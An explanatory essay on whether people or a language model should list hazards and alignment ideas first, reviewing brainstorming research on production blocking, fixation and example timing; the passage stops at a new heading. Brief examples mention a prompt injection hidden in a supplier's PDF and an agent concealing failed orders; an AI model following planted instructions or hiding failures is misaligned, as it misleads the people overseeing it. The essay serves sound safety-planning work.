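# Ordering Human and AI Idea Generation in Hazard Identification and Alignment Brainstorming

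## The choice of order and how its results are counted

Hazard identification is the part of safety work where people list what could go wrong with a system so they can prevent it or prepare for it. Engineers do it for chemical plants, cars and medical devices, and companies increasingly do it for AI systems. For most of its history, people wrote these lists themselves, alone or in meetings. A language model can now produce a few dozen plausible hazards in under a minute, so a team has to decide whether the people or the model should write first, or whether both should write without seeing each other's work.

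Suppose a company wants an AI agent, a language model that acts through software, to do its purchasing. The agent will read suppliers' e-mails, compare offers and place orders. Four engineers have an afternoon to list what could go wrong, with a language model open on one of their laptops.

In human-first generation, people write their own list before they see any AI suggestion, and the AI then adds to it or challenges it. In AI-first generation, the AI writes a list, and people review and extend it. In parallel generation, people and the AI each write a list without seeing the other's, and someone then merges the lists.

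The same choice comes up for three kinds of item. A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm, such as the agent paying a forged invoice. An alignment research idea is a proposal for a study or method that would help make AI systems do what people intend, such as a test of whether the agent conceals failed orders. An attack vector is a way someone could make the system misbehave, such as an instruction hidden in a supplier's PDF.

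*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) formally defines the three orders for safety engineering as Human-Initiated Exploration (human-first), Serial Dependency (AI-first) and Independent Analysis (parallel). They differ mainly in who has seen whose list at the moment of writing, and less in timing. In parallel generation, the AI can run the night before as long as nobody opens its list. People start human-first and parallel work in the same way, but the AI is given their list only in human-first work. Siddique describes AI-first as the dominant pattern in practice, because it looks efficient to let the AI draft and have engineers check.

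In real sessions, teams may choose the order themselves. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes ten workshops in which teams listed the benefits and risks of an AI system and ways to reduce the risks. Some teams had an AI tool in the sidebar and some did not. The tool was available from the start, but one participant reported that nobody on the team wanted it until they had ideas of their own. That team worked human-first, but its session was labelled only "with AI".

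### The measures

Quantity is the number of ideas left after removing duplicates. It is the easiest measure but also the crudest, because ten variations on "the agent orders the wrong amount" can count as ten ideas.

Counting categories partly fixes this. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, sorted ideas for fitness products into 28 categories of industry context, psychological need and product form. On average, 100 ideas from ten people, ten from each, covered 26.3 categories, while 100 ideas from ten separate GPT-4o sessions, ten from each, covered 18.8. Counting only the ideas would not have shown this difference.

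Coverage is the measure closest to what a safety team wants:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant items found}}{\text{all relevant items}}$$

If the purchasing agent has 60 real hazards and the list contains 24 of them, coverage is 40%. The trouble is the 60. In real safety work nobody knows the denominator. Siddique argues that no one can verify before deployment that an analysis has caught every failure that could lead to harm: new failure modes turn up through incidents, often years after the design decisions, and companies tend to keep their incident records closed. Researchers can substitute a reference list that experts have compiled, but then they are measuring agreement with the experts, and a real hazard that the experts missed earns nothing. (It is also possible to estimate the unseen remainder from the overlap between independent lists.)

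Novelty is how unusual an idea is, judged by raters or by how rarely others propose it. Average quality is the mean rating of the ideas on a list, using a scale that fits the task, such as likely purchases for a product or plausibility or severity for a risk. The quality of the best idea is the rating of the top idea or, in practice, the top few.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes novelty and quality, which are properties of a single idea, from diversity, which is a property of a set of ideas. It illustrates the distinction with three products for students: an adjustable book holder, an adjustable laptop riser and a strap that fastens a water bottle to a backpack. The book holder and the riser solve nearly the same problem in nearly the same way, so they are similar to each other however novel either one may be, while the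 strap is very different from both.

Pooled diversity puts a number on this for the ideas of many people or many AI runs together. Software converts each idea into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The distance between two ideas is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, close to 0 for near-copies and larger for unrelated ideas. The usual summary, which appears in both *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) and *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026), is the average over all pairs. For N ideas with embeddings z:

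$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(z_i, z_j)\right)$$

The fraction in front divides the sum by the number of pairs. If the distances were 0.2 between holder and riser, 0.8 between holder and strap, and 0.9 between riser and strap, D would be 1.9 divided by 3, or about 0.63.

The average can make a repetitive pool look diverse. Suppose a pool holds five copies of one idea and five copies of another, and the two ideas are 0.9 apart. Of the 45 pairs, 25 pair one idea with the other, so D is 0.5 even though the pool contains only two distinct ideas. *Anchorless Diversification* therefore also reports each idea's distance to its nearest neighbour, which in this pool is zero.

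Embedding similarity also depends on wording. Deng and colleagues give the example of two people who both recommended eating more fruit, one of whom also mentioned vegetables. Their ideas had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. The AI's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because it described both with the same sensors, tracking and companion app. The gap in diversity between people and the model's default output had the same direction under both measures, but in standardized terms it was two to three times as large with embeddings as with categories. The size of any embedding-based gap is therefore suspect.

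### Which measure fits which task

A hazard list fails by omission, and good entries don't make up for a missing one. A team that finds 49 of 50 hazards has 98% coverage but may have missed the one that kills somebody. Weighting hazards by severity helps, but severity depends on the setting. In Siddique's running example of a care robot, an unexpected arm movement is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of a person with dementia.

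A research programme, by contrast, can pursue only a few ideas, and a bad one wastes little more than the time it takes to discard it. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2009) argue in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* that, in product innovation, most firms would prefer 20 bad ideas and one outstanding one to 21 merely good ones. A pool's best idea improves with more ideas, a higher average quality and a wider spread of quality. To illustrate the effect of spread, suppose every idea in one pool rates 5 out of 10, while half the ideas in another rate 9 and half rate 1. Both pools average 5, but the second pool's best ideas rate four points higher. People still have to recognise a great idea, and Girotra and colleagues found that their groups were weak at this.

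When people brainstorm attack vectors, a tester who has to prove that a system is breakable needs only one that works, while the system's defenders need a list that covers the possible attacks.

The choice of measure can reverse a result, as it did when Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 product ideas that business students wrote in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4 in 2023. Of the 40 ideas that potential customers most wanted to buy, 35 came from GPT-4. The students' ideas were rated slightly more novel, averaging about 41% against 36 to 37% for GPT-4's, and were more diverse as a set. GPT-4's list would therefore be the better choice for finding one good product, but there is reason to prefer the students' list for mapping the whole field. The study covered inexpensive products for college students, so it doesn't establish whether the same holds for hazards.

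### One hour, three ways of counting

An invented example shows how which order looks better can depend on whose ideas are counted. Ten companies are about to deploy the same purchasing agent. Each has one engineer spend an hour identifying hazards with the same language model, which gives all ten the same suggestions. Checking a suggestion takes a minute and a half.

Under AI-first, the engineer spends 45 minutes checking 30 suggestions and the last 15 minutes adding 4 hazards. Under human-first, the engineer writes 12 hazards and then has time to check 15 suggestions, all of them new because the AI has seen the 12. Parallel generation also gives 12 hazards and 15 checked suggestions, but 6 of the suggestions repeat hazards the engineer wrote.

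For the last row of the table, we assume that 6 of each engineer's 12 hazards are obvious ones that all ten engineers write down, and that the other 6 occur to nobody else. We also assume that none of the 4 additions occurs to anyone else, which favors AI-first.

| What counts | Human-first | AI-first | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards the engineer wrote | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hazards on the joint list | 27 | 34 | 21 |
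| Distinct hazards across ten companies | 81 | 70 | 75 |

AI-first ranks worst by the engineer's own output, best by the joint list, and worst again across the ten companies, where its 30 shared suggestions count only once. The ten-company ranking is fragile, because if each engineer has 4 hazards that nobody else thinks of instead of 6, the human-first total falls from 81 to 63 and AI-first ranks best. None of the rows measures coverage, because an entry may not be a real hazard. If only 24 of the 34 entries on the AI-first list are real hazards, against 25 of the 27 on the human-first list, the human-first list has better coverage despite being shorter.

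A company that cares only about its own deployment should look at the joint list. The total across companies matters to a regulator, or to anyone worried that a whole industry will overlook the same thing. People who use the same AI can converge on similar ideas. *New in Nature*, the Mack Institute's summary of a study by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, describes people inventing a toy from a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas shared overlapping concepts, while those who worked without it produced no overlapping ideas. Nine of the ChatGPT users independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

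The gap between a person's ideas and the joint list shows up in safety work as well. For a chatbot companion, the teams with AI in the study by Govers and colleagues produced 48% more items than the teams without. That figure lumps together benefits, risks and mitigations. Counting risks alone, which is what a hazard analyst would do, the lead is 96 to 80, or 20%. For a system that allocates donor kidneys it is 46 to 42. (The paper puts the overall lead in the kidney case at 22%, but the counts in its own results table add up to 41%.)

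Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. If that share holds for both systems together, the AI-assisted teams wrote at least 285 items themselves, compared with 261 from the unassisted teams. Their lead was 46% on the joint lists, but it could be as small as 9% in what people wrote. With only five teams on each side, a gap of that size may only reflect who was on each team.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

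A comparison of orders should first equalise the number of people and their total time. Girotra and colleagues compared four people who worked as a team throughout with four who worked alone and then met. The earlier experiments they review also equalised total person-time, by pooling the lists of people who had worked alone into what psychologists call a nominal group. The worked figures that Siddique uses to compare the orders break this rule, because parallel generation has three human analysts while AI-first and human-first have one each. Part of any difference therefore comes from the extra people.

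Differences in working time are easier to miss. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, had 60 people collect supporting points for a health claim. Half could use an AI from the start, and half only after writing at least three points of their own. The late group submitted an average of 5.6 distinct ideas and the early group 3.9, a lead of 44%. But the late group also worked longer, averaging 711 seconds against 575, and dividing ideas by minutes cuts the lead to roughly 16%. The task also asked everyone for at least three points. The early group could reach that minimum with the AI's help and stop there, while the late group had to reach it unaided before the AI became available to add more.

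The AI's contribution is the hardest thing to equalise. Both arms need the same model, with the same information about the system and the same instructions, and people should see the same number of suggestions. In the invented example above, the AI-first engineers check 30 suggestions and the others check 15, which accounts for the whole AI-first lead on the joint list. When a study compares people with AI, both also need the same instructions. Deng and colleagues complain that studies often give the model a prompting technique that the human participants never receive, so nobody can tell whether the technique closed the gap or would have helped people too.

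The rule for crediting ideas also has to match what the experimenter wants to measure. Qin and colleagues counted every distinct idea a participant submitted, whether or not the AI had helped with it. That is a sound way to measure the joint list, but it doesn't measure how many ideas people had on their own. To get both numbers, an experimenter has to record where each idea came from during the session.

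## Why people list more ideas apart than in a talking group

Alex Osborn, the American advertising executive who coined the word "brainstorming", favoured having teams meet to generate ideas over having their members work separately. He gave groups four rules: produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, combine and improve earlier ones, and criticise nothing. He claimed in 1957 that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group that followed these rules as when working alone.

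In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block tested Osborn's claim that people think of about twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Twelve groups of four men brainstormed together on three problems, and 48 other men worked on the same problems alone. The researchers then pooled the lists of those 48 at random, four at a time, to make twelve nominal groups. Contrary to Osborn's claim, the nominal groups had nearly twice as many distinct ideas as the groups that talked.

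Other researchers repeatedly found the same result. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared the two arrangements. Nominal groups, whose members work apart, produced more ideas in 18 of them and tied in the other four. All four ties came from experiments with pairs. In experiments with groups of three or more, nominal groups produced more ideas in all 17. One of the 18 experiments, reported by Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963) in *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, recruited 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the manufacturer 3M rather than students.

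The results on quality were less consistent, largely because researchers measured different things. Six studies added up the quality ratings of all the ideas in a pool, and nominal groups scored higher in all six, which is unsurprising because they had more ideas to add up. Results for average quality, the number of good ideas and the number of unusual ideas showed no consistent pattern, and sometimes differed between topics within one study.

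In their review *Group Creativity*, Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020) conclude that people who produce more ideas also produce more good ones, but their average idea is no better. Producing more ideas is still useful for a hazard list, which fails when it leaves hazards out.

(A teaching handout attached to one online copy of Diehl and Stroebe's paper makes the gap in quality look enormous. It gives the "percentage of good ideas" as 20.8% for talking groups and 79.2% for people working apart. Those figures are each side's share of all the good ideas in one experiment. The proportion of ideas that were good was about 9% in the talking groups and 13% in the nominal ones.)

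### Three explanations

Production blocking is the loss of ideas while people wait to speak. Only one person speaks at a time in a conversation, so at any moment three of our four engineers are listening or holding an idea back. Fear of evaluation keeps people from saying things that might look foolish, even when the rules forbid criticism. Free riding means making less effort because others will supply the ideas. People are more tempted to do it when nobody can tell who contributed what or when their own contribution seems unnecessary.

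Much of the early evidence fitted more than one of these explanations. In a 1969 experiment by Collaros and Anderson, people produced the fewest ideas when they believed everyone else in the group had experience of such groups. This looks like fear of being judged by experts, but Diehl and Stroebe point out that it could equally be free riding, because a person who thinks the others are better at the job may see little reason to try. Larger groups fell further behind their nominal counterparts, but people in larger groups also wait longer to speak, and their individual effort is harder to notice.

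Diehl and Stroebe therefore ran four experiments that varied the suspected causes. To test free riding, they gave 48 schoolboys aged 15 to 17 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. Some believed the researchers would assess each person's output, while others believed they would assess only the combined output of four people.

Individual assessment raised the talking groups' average from 23.7 ideas to 32.3, and the nominal groups' from 64.7 to 84.3. Free riding therefore reduced output by roughly a quarter. But it didn't explain the main gap between the two kinds of group, because talking groups whose members expected individual assessment still had only half as many ideas as nominal groups whose members didn't.

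The next experiment dealt with fear of evaluation. Thirty-six psychology students brainstormed alone. Some had no audience, while others believed either that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror or that a psychology class would later watch them on video. Averaged over the four topics, an audience cut output from about 47 ideas to about 26. The researchers had expected this drop only for controversial topics, such as how to reduce the number of guest workers, but it was just as large when students were asked how to improve television entertainment.

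So an audience can silence people, but that doesn't establish that fear is what holds groups back. If it were, members of a talking group would already be afraid, so they would lose few further ideas to an outside audience, while people working alone would lose many. Diehl and Stroebe tested this with 64 students and found no statistically reliable difference between the two losses. Across all conditions, talking groups averaged 41 ideas and nominal groups 82. The lack of a reliable difference in the losses is weak evidence against fear as a cause. With only two groups in each of eight conditions, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, as the researchers acknowledge.

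### The experiment with the lights

Diehl and Stroebe could not remove the waiting from a conversation, so in their fourth experiment they imposed waiting on people who sat in separate rooms.

Each room had a microphone and a panel of four lights, one for each participant. A participant's own light was green and the other three were red. When somebody spoke, a sensor switched on that person's light in every room and switched it off after 1.5 seconds of silence.

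In two conditions, participants could speak only when no other light was on. They heard the others through earphones in one of these conditions and heard nothing in the other. In a third condition, the lights worked as before, but participants heard nobody and could speak whenever they liked. These were compared with ordinary groups around a table and ordinary individuals with no lights.

Sixty psychology students were asked how to reduce unemployment in Germany. They practiced on another topic for eight minutes, then had 15 minutes for the task. All of them expected to be assessed individually, so expectations about assessment could not cause more free riding in one condition than in another.

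| Condition | Had to wait | Heard others | Distinct ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group around a table | Yes | Yes | 55.67 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, with earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.67 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, no earphones | Yes | No | 45.67 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | No | No | 102.67 |
| Individuals without lights | No | No | 106.00 |

People who had to wait produced fewer than half as many ideas as people who didn't, and whether they had to wait accounted for 96% of the variance between the conditions. Taking away the earphones made no significant difference. This counts against two other explanations, that people fear the others' judgment and that the others' ideas distract them. Participants without earphones knew that the others couldn't hear them, and they couldn't hear anyone else's ideas, but their output was still low.

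Sixty students make only 15 sets of four, or three per condition. That is enough to detect a twofold difference, but not a much smaller one. For example, the ordinary groups had 18 more ideas than the groups with lights and earphones, which may be due to chance. It may also be because the lights limit when people can speak more strictly than ordinary conversation, in which people can interrupt.

*The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking*, a 1992 thesis, tested a larger sample of 171 psychology students in groups of three. Groups with little production blocking came up with significantly more ideas than groups with a lot of it, while outside evaluation had no significant adverse effect.

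It is less obvious why waiting does so much damage. The talking groups weren't short of time, since talk filled only 73% of their session. Diehl and Stroebe suspected that a person holding on to one idea has little short-term memory left for developing the next. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx followed this up in *Production blocking and idea generation* by making individuals at computers wait before they could state an idea. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of this research, concludes that blocking does interfere with thinking.

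Diehl and Stroebe also suggested that motivation differs, because a person alone with a microphone feels obliged to fill the 15 minutes, while a group member can relax and let others talk. If that is partly right, blocking and free riding overlap, and the experiment with the lights doesn't separate them as cleanly as the table suggests.

Either way, Rietzschel and Nijstad report that the loss disappears when people can type or write at the same time instead of taking turns.

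### The dispute over the cause

Mullen, Johnson and Salas came to a different view of the causes in a 1991 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies statistically. They confirmed that talking groups do worse than nominal ones in both quantity and quality. The loss grew with group size. It was also larger when an experimenter was present, when participants spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down, and when people in the nominal groups worked alone rather than separately in each other's presence.

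Mullen and colleagues thought this pattern fitted social explanations, such as fear of evaluation, very well. They found it only marginally consistent with procedural explanations, such as blocking, and highly inconsistent with economic ones, such as free riding.

Stroebe and Diehl objected that the method couldn't support this conclusion. Talking groups always work under blocking and nominal groups never do, so the two differed in blocking in every comparison in the meta-analysis. Comparing studies on the four features that Mullen and colleagues examined could therefore show what makes the loss larger or smaller, but it couldn't show that blocking was unimportant.

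The objection seems right about the main cause, because the experiment with the lights varied blocking directly, which the meta-analysis couldn't do. But the meta-analysis is still useful to anyone planning a hazard session, because workplaces have conditions similar to an experimenter in the room and a running tape recorder. A manager who sits in, or a recording that goes to the legal department, could plausibly make people hold back as well.

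### When a meeting loses less

A facilitator can apparently make up the difference. Offner and colleagues reported in 1996 that talking groups with a facilitator produced more ideas than groups without one, and did about as well as nominal groups. Pauses had no important effect, and neither did recording ideas on a flip chart, possibly because everybody then has to wait for the writer. Someone usually chairs a formal hazard study, so a well-run one may lose much less than half its ideas, though the evidence for this is a single study of ordinary brainstorming.

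The advantage of working apart also shrinks as people accumulate evidence that their ideas must fit. In *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence*, McGlynn, McGurk and colleagues (2004) had people work out a rule from evidence that built up over a series of trials. Some brainstormed possible rules early in the task and others late. Nominal groups of four came up with more possible rules than face-to-face groups of four, but their lead was smaller late in the task.

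Something similar may be true of hazards, although the experiment didn't involve any. Before the purchasing agent goes live, almost anything might go wrong with it, so the engineers have good reason to list ideas separately. Once it has paid a forged invoice and they have the logs, only a few explanations fit the facts, and they probably lose fewer ideas by discussing the problem together.

Teams are unlikely to discover this from their own experience. McGlynn and colleagues found that members of both kinds of group thought group brainstorming was more effective. According to Rietzschel and Nijstad, people in North America, Western Europe and Japan share this belief. An engineer who leaves a lively meeting convinced it was productive cannot see the list the same four people would have written apart.

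Diehl and Stroebe recommend that people first develop ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. The meeting needs care because groups don't choose well. In several experiments that Rietzschel and Nijstad review, groups selected ideas that were no better than the average of those available, and they seemed to prefer feasible ideas to original ones. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, found that nominal groups produced more ideas than talking groups, and that their ideas were more original. If a team rejects whatever sounds far-fetched at the review meeting, it could therefore lose much of what it gained by working apart.

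### Which causes remain when the partner is an AI

An engineer working with a language model never has to wait for a turn to speak. Waiting is the best-supported cause of the twofold loss of ideas in talking groups, so that figure is not a sound estimate of what people lose in AI-first work.

Reading others' ideas may cause some of the same loss as waiting to speak. If the engineer has half an idea about duplicate orders when thirty AI suggestions appear on the screen, reading them all first means having to keep that half-idea in mind. People also tend to stay close to ideas they have just read, which is a separate problem. The experiment with the lights can't show how much this matters, because none of its conditions let people both hear others' ideas and speak whenever they liked, which is the combination closest to working beside an AI. Writing the half-idea down before reading on is an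 easy precaution.

Fear of evaluation ought to be weaker with a machine, and some indirect evidence supports this. In *Electronic Brainstorming With a Chatbot Partner*, Wieland, de Wit and de Rooij (2022) asked 120 people to suggest responses to overpopulation in a ten-minute online chat. Every participant chatted with the same script, which sent 14 prepared ideas on a timer and once disparaged the participant's ideas. People who believed their partner was a chatbot contributed 12.9 ideas on average, compared with 8.7 for those who believed it was a student assistant.

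Yet the two groups scored almost identically on a questionnaire about fear of being judged, 2.57 and 2.58 out of 5. Wieland and colleagues conclude that reduced fear doesn't explain the gain, but the questionnaire may not be good enough to rule it out. In Diehl and Stroebe's experiment with the mirror and the camera, an audience reduced the number of ideas people produced by nearly half, though they didn't report feeling any less at ease. The chatbot study gives a reason to prefer a chatbot to a human stranger as a partner, but it had no condition in which people worked alone, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot is better than no partner.

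If using an AI makes people less nervous about sharing ideas, the effect may not last. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, argue that people will tell a model things they wouldn't say in a meeting, but that rank and status matter again as soon as a group evaluates the results. They suggest that people generate ideas privately, that the organisation pools them without names, and that a group then reviews the pool in a structured way. They base this proposal on earlier research and did not test it. Its first step also depends on the chat actually being private, which it isn't if an engineer's manager can read the logs.

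Free riding looks like the cause most likely to persist when people work with an AI model. Diehl and Stroebe thought it a minor factor in their experiments because making suggestions took little effort and participants had to stay for the full session anyway. Finding hazards in a real system is harder work, so by the same reasoning people should be more tempted to free ride. A model that can list thirty hazards in a minute is also likely to make a person's contribution seem less necessary.

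One small experiment fits this worry. In *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (Kamada, Manakitrungrueng and Yuizono, 2025), groups of three brainstormed by text chat, first without an AI and then with one in the channel. The people in each group contributed an average of 17.4 ideas of their own without the AI and 8.1 with it. They could type whenever they liked in both rounds, so waiting for a turn can't explain the drop. Tiredness might, because the round with the AI always came second. The experiment also had only 24 participants, and the drop in their self-reported effort was too small to rule out chance.

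The older research suggests two ways to keep people trying. One is to give each person a different task. In a 1982 experiment by Harkins and Petty, people in groups listed possible uses for an object on unsigned cards. They wrote more when they believed that each member had a different object, even though nobody could trace a card to its author. The engineers could copy this by taking payment approvals themselves and leaving the supplier e-mails to the AI, but then only the engineers or only the AI would read each part of the system.

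The alternative is to let everyone cover everything and record who wrote each entry. When Diehl and Stroebe told the schoolboys that each person's ideas would count individually, output rose by about a third, both in talking groups and among those working alone. They had also told the boys that quantity was what mattered. In the experiment where people expected judges to rate their ideas for quality and originality, those who could be identified listed far fewer ideas. An engineer who puts names on a hazard list should therefore make clear that nobody will hold a weak entry against its author.

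## What seeing other people's ideas does, and when to exchange them

People who work apart don't have to wait for each other, but they also miss whatever their colleagues' ideas would have made them think of. If one engineer mentions a supplier that changes its bank details, another may remember that the purchasing agent keeps an old address book, and add a hazard that neither would have listed alone. Psychologists call this gain cognitive stimulation. Reading other people's ideas can also narrow people's thinking, which psychologists call fixation. Once somebody has raised payment fraud, all four may keep thinking about payments and never get to the agent's spending limits.

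### How one idea leads to another

Nijstad and Stroebe's model, search for ideas in associative memory (SIAM), accounts for both effects. They set it out in *How the group affects the mind* (2006). *Providing Timely Examples Improves the Quantity and Quality of Generated Ideas*, by Siangliulue, Chan and colleagues, describes the model's two kinds of memory. Long-term memory is permanent and unlimited, while working memory holds only a little information for a short time. Knowledge in long-term memory is grouped into clusters called images, each made up of a core concept and its features. Siangliulue and colleagues give the example of a hotel, whose features are that it has rooms, has a swimming pool and is cheap. For the engineers, an image might be an invoice, with its sender, amount, due date and bank account.

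The search then runs like this:

1. The person holds some cues in working memory, such as the question, their understanding of the problem and the ideas they have just had.
2. The cues bring an image into working memory. Chance plays a part, but an image with a stronger link to the cue is likelier to come up, as *Theoretical exploration of task features that facilitate student sensemaking in physics* (2023) explains.
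3. The person turns the image's features into ideas by combining them with other knowledge. From the invoice, an engineer might get a forged sender, a misplaced decimal point and a bill that the agent pays twice.
4. Each new idea becomes a cue itself. An image that is already in working memory is likely to come up again, so the next idea tends to be close to the last one.
5. Sooner or later the search comes up empty. The person needs a different cue to reach another part of memory, and after enough empty searches they give up.

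Somebody else's idea is a cue from outside, and its effect depends on when it arrives. An engineer who has run out of thoughts about invoices gets a new starting point for free. An engineer who is halfway through them may lose the image from working memory, along with the ideas it would still have produced. (Waiting for a turn to speak does damage at both stages, retrieving images and turning them into ideas.)

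The lost ideas may be the better ones, because people start with whatever is easiest to retrieve. Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, gives the example of uses for a brick, where many people first suggest building something and few ever think of a percussion instrument. Rietzschel also cites a 1968 experiment by Manske and Davis in which people's ideas became more original as the session went on. An engineer who starts reading colleagues' lists after three minutes has probably listed only the hazards that everybody would list.

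The model may also help explain why people overrate group brainstorming. Nijstad and Stroebe found that empty searches largely determine how long people persist and how much they enjoy the task. In a group, other people's ideas fill the gaps left by these searches, so a member may enjoy the session more without producing more ideas.

### How examples narrow or widen a list

Jansson and Smith named design fixation in 1991. *Spinneret* (2020) recounts that they compared people who saw a sample solution to a design problem with people who didn't, and that those who saw it tended to produce very similar designs. *Using fMRI to deepen our understanding of design fixation* (2019) quotes their definition, which begins with "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". Siangliulue and colleagues cite experiments in which people borrowed elements from examples they knew to be poor, and others in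 which experts did much the same as novices.

Kohn and Smith (2010), in *Collaborative fixation*, looked for the same effect in group brainstorming. Across three experiments, people who exchanged ideas explored fewer domains than people who didn't, and their ideas conformed to others' suggestions. Kohn's thesis, *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, also reports that the ideas became less novel. It tested whether a break would reduce the fixation, with mixed results.

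Exploring fewer domains is a serious fault in a hazard list, but exchanging ideas doesn't always cause it. The effect seems to depend heavily on how varied the examples are. In *Cognitive stimulation and interference in groups*, Nijstad (2002) had people generate ideas while reading other people's. Those who read ideas from a wide range of categories produced a more varied list than a control group. Those who read many ideas from only a few categories produced more ideas within each category. According to Rietzschel, both groups of readers produced the same number of ideas in total, but the second group covered fewer categories.

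Fixation and stimulation look like one process with different inputs. Reading thirty payment hazards will probably lead the engineers to explore payments in more depth, which is what they want if payments are the most dangerous part of the system. Reading one hazard from each part of the system is more likely to widen the list. Nijstad found that reading others' ideas generally helped because people moved to a new category faster. That fits the model well, since the slow step is finding a new cue once the old one stops producing ideas.

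People can also get fresh cues without seeing anyone else's ideas. Rietzschel describes a 1996 experiment in which Dennis, Valacich and colleagues split a topic into subcategories and had people work through them one at a time. These people produced more ideas, and more good ideas, than people who tackled the whole topic at once. Coskun and colleagues found in 2000 that splitting a problem raised output both in groups that talked and among people who worked separately. The engineers could consider e-mail reading, price comparison and ordering one at a time. The names of these parts would then provide some of the cues that examples provide, without giving the engineers a specific hazard to copy.

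### When to show examples

Siangliulue and colleagues tested timing directly in 2015. They gave online workers 15 minutes each to invent products that use an imaginary touch-sensitive fabric that can display images and video. The researchers had prepared 15 examples, in sets of three chosen for quality and variety. One group saw no examples, and a second could press a button to get a set. A third group received a set whenever they had typed nothing for 30 seconds, and a fourth received one at the start and another every three minutes.

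| When examples appeared | Participants | Ideas per person | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 25 | 10.9 | −0.18 |
| On request | 19 | 10.9 | 0.18 |
| After 30 idle seconds | 28 | 13.8 | −0.01 |
| At the start and every three minutes | 25 | 8.8 | 0.05 |

(Novelty is in standard deviations from each rater's own average, so zero is an average idea.)

People who received examples when they went quiet wrote 57% more ideas than people who received them on a timer. This was the only difference in the number of ideas between any two groups that chance couldn't easily explain. Siangliulue and colleagues also stress that the timer group wrote two fewer ideas per person than the group with no examples, but with 25 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

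People who asked for examples produced reliably more novel ideas than people who saw none or received them when idle, but not more novel ideas than the timer group. The groups' ideas did not differ reliably in rated value.

People who asked for examples also used them more. The first idea a person wrote after seeing a set of examples borrowed some feature from it in 84% of cases when they had asked for the set, and in 53% when they hadn't. Only 4 of 145 ideas were outright copies. People who ask for examples may use them more because they know they are stuck and pay attention to what they get. The researchers suspect that unrequested examples worked partly as a sign that somebody was watching, which would explain why people who received them wrote more without writing anything more novel.

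The novelty result has two weaknesses. Siangliulue and colleagues dropped 7 of the 26 people in the request group because they had asked for examples once or not at all. They dropped nobody from the other groups for ignoring the examples. And "on request" didn't always mean "after my own ideas": 15 of the remaining 19 people said they asked when they ran out, but 6 said they had asked before starting. (Participants could give more than one answer.)

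Earlier experiments on timing had conflicting results. Tseng and colleagues found that loosely related examples helped people more if they saw them during a break, after working on the problem for some time, than before starting. Moss and colleagues found the same with hints for problems that people had left unsolved. But Kulkarni and colleagues found that early or repeated examples made people's work more creative and that late ones did not. They showed the examples on a fixed schedule, so "late" may not have meant that people were stuck. Still, their result and the timer group's average novelty are both evidence against the idea that early examples ruin originality. The stronger argument for writing first is that it preserves the ideas a person already has.

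### When everybody reads the same thing

Seeing an example can help each person and still hurt the group. In *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine*, Oppenheimer and Patterson (2025) gave students three minutes to list uses for an umbrella or a shield, and let half of them use Google. At the time, a search for umbrella uses led straight to a page with ten suggestions, while a search for shield uses produced only two.

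Students with Google listed 9.7 uses for the umbrella on average, compared with 7.8 for students without it. Oppenheimer and Patterson drew thousands of random nominal groups of each size from 1 to 20 and counted the distinct uses in each group's pooled list. The Google users had more distinct uses in groups of up to eight, but the students without Google had more in groups of nine or more.

The reversal happened because Google users kept finding the same uses. Thirteen of the 68 Google users listed the same first three uses in the same order. Only one student each listed 31 of the uses, and 20 of those came from the 55 students without Google. That is about one unique use for every three students without Google and one for every six with it.

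The results for shields were less clear-cut. Google made no reliable difference to individuals, and pooled lists from students without it were longer at every group size. But students who used Google tended to give less common uses, which Oppenheimer and Patterson hadn't expected.

A single list of hazards shared with a whole team, or a single AI's suggestions, could work the same way as the search page, although a search page isn't a colleague. A team of four engineers is well below the group size at which the umbrella result reversed, but a company with thirty reviewers is above it and would do better to show different reviewers different examples.

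It also seems to matter whose ideas a person reads. *From semantic memory to collective creativity* (2026) simulates each person as a network of linked concepts that produces ideas by wandering along the links. When one network sees another's path, it adds any links it lacked. The less two networks overlapped beforehand, the more the exchange helped. This result is better as an illustration than as evidence, because it follows almost directly from the fact that a network can't gain links it already has. *Creativity in temporal social networks* (2019) makes a similar argument about real people, that a rare idea has a better chance of prompting something new because the reader is less likely to have had it already. In its experiment, people who saw peers' ideas showed a gain over people who worked alone.

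For the engineers, this suggests swapping lists with someone who knows a different part of the business. A list from someone in accounts payable will probably help them think of more new hazards than one from another software engineer.

### Exchanging ideas in writing

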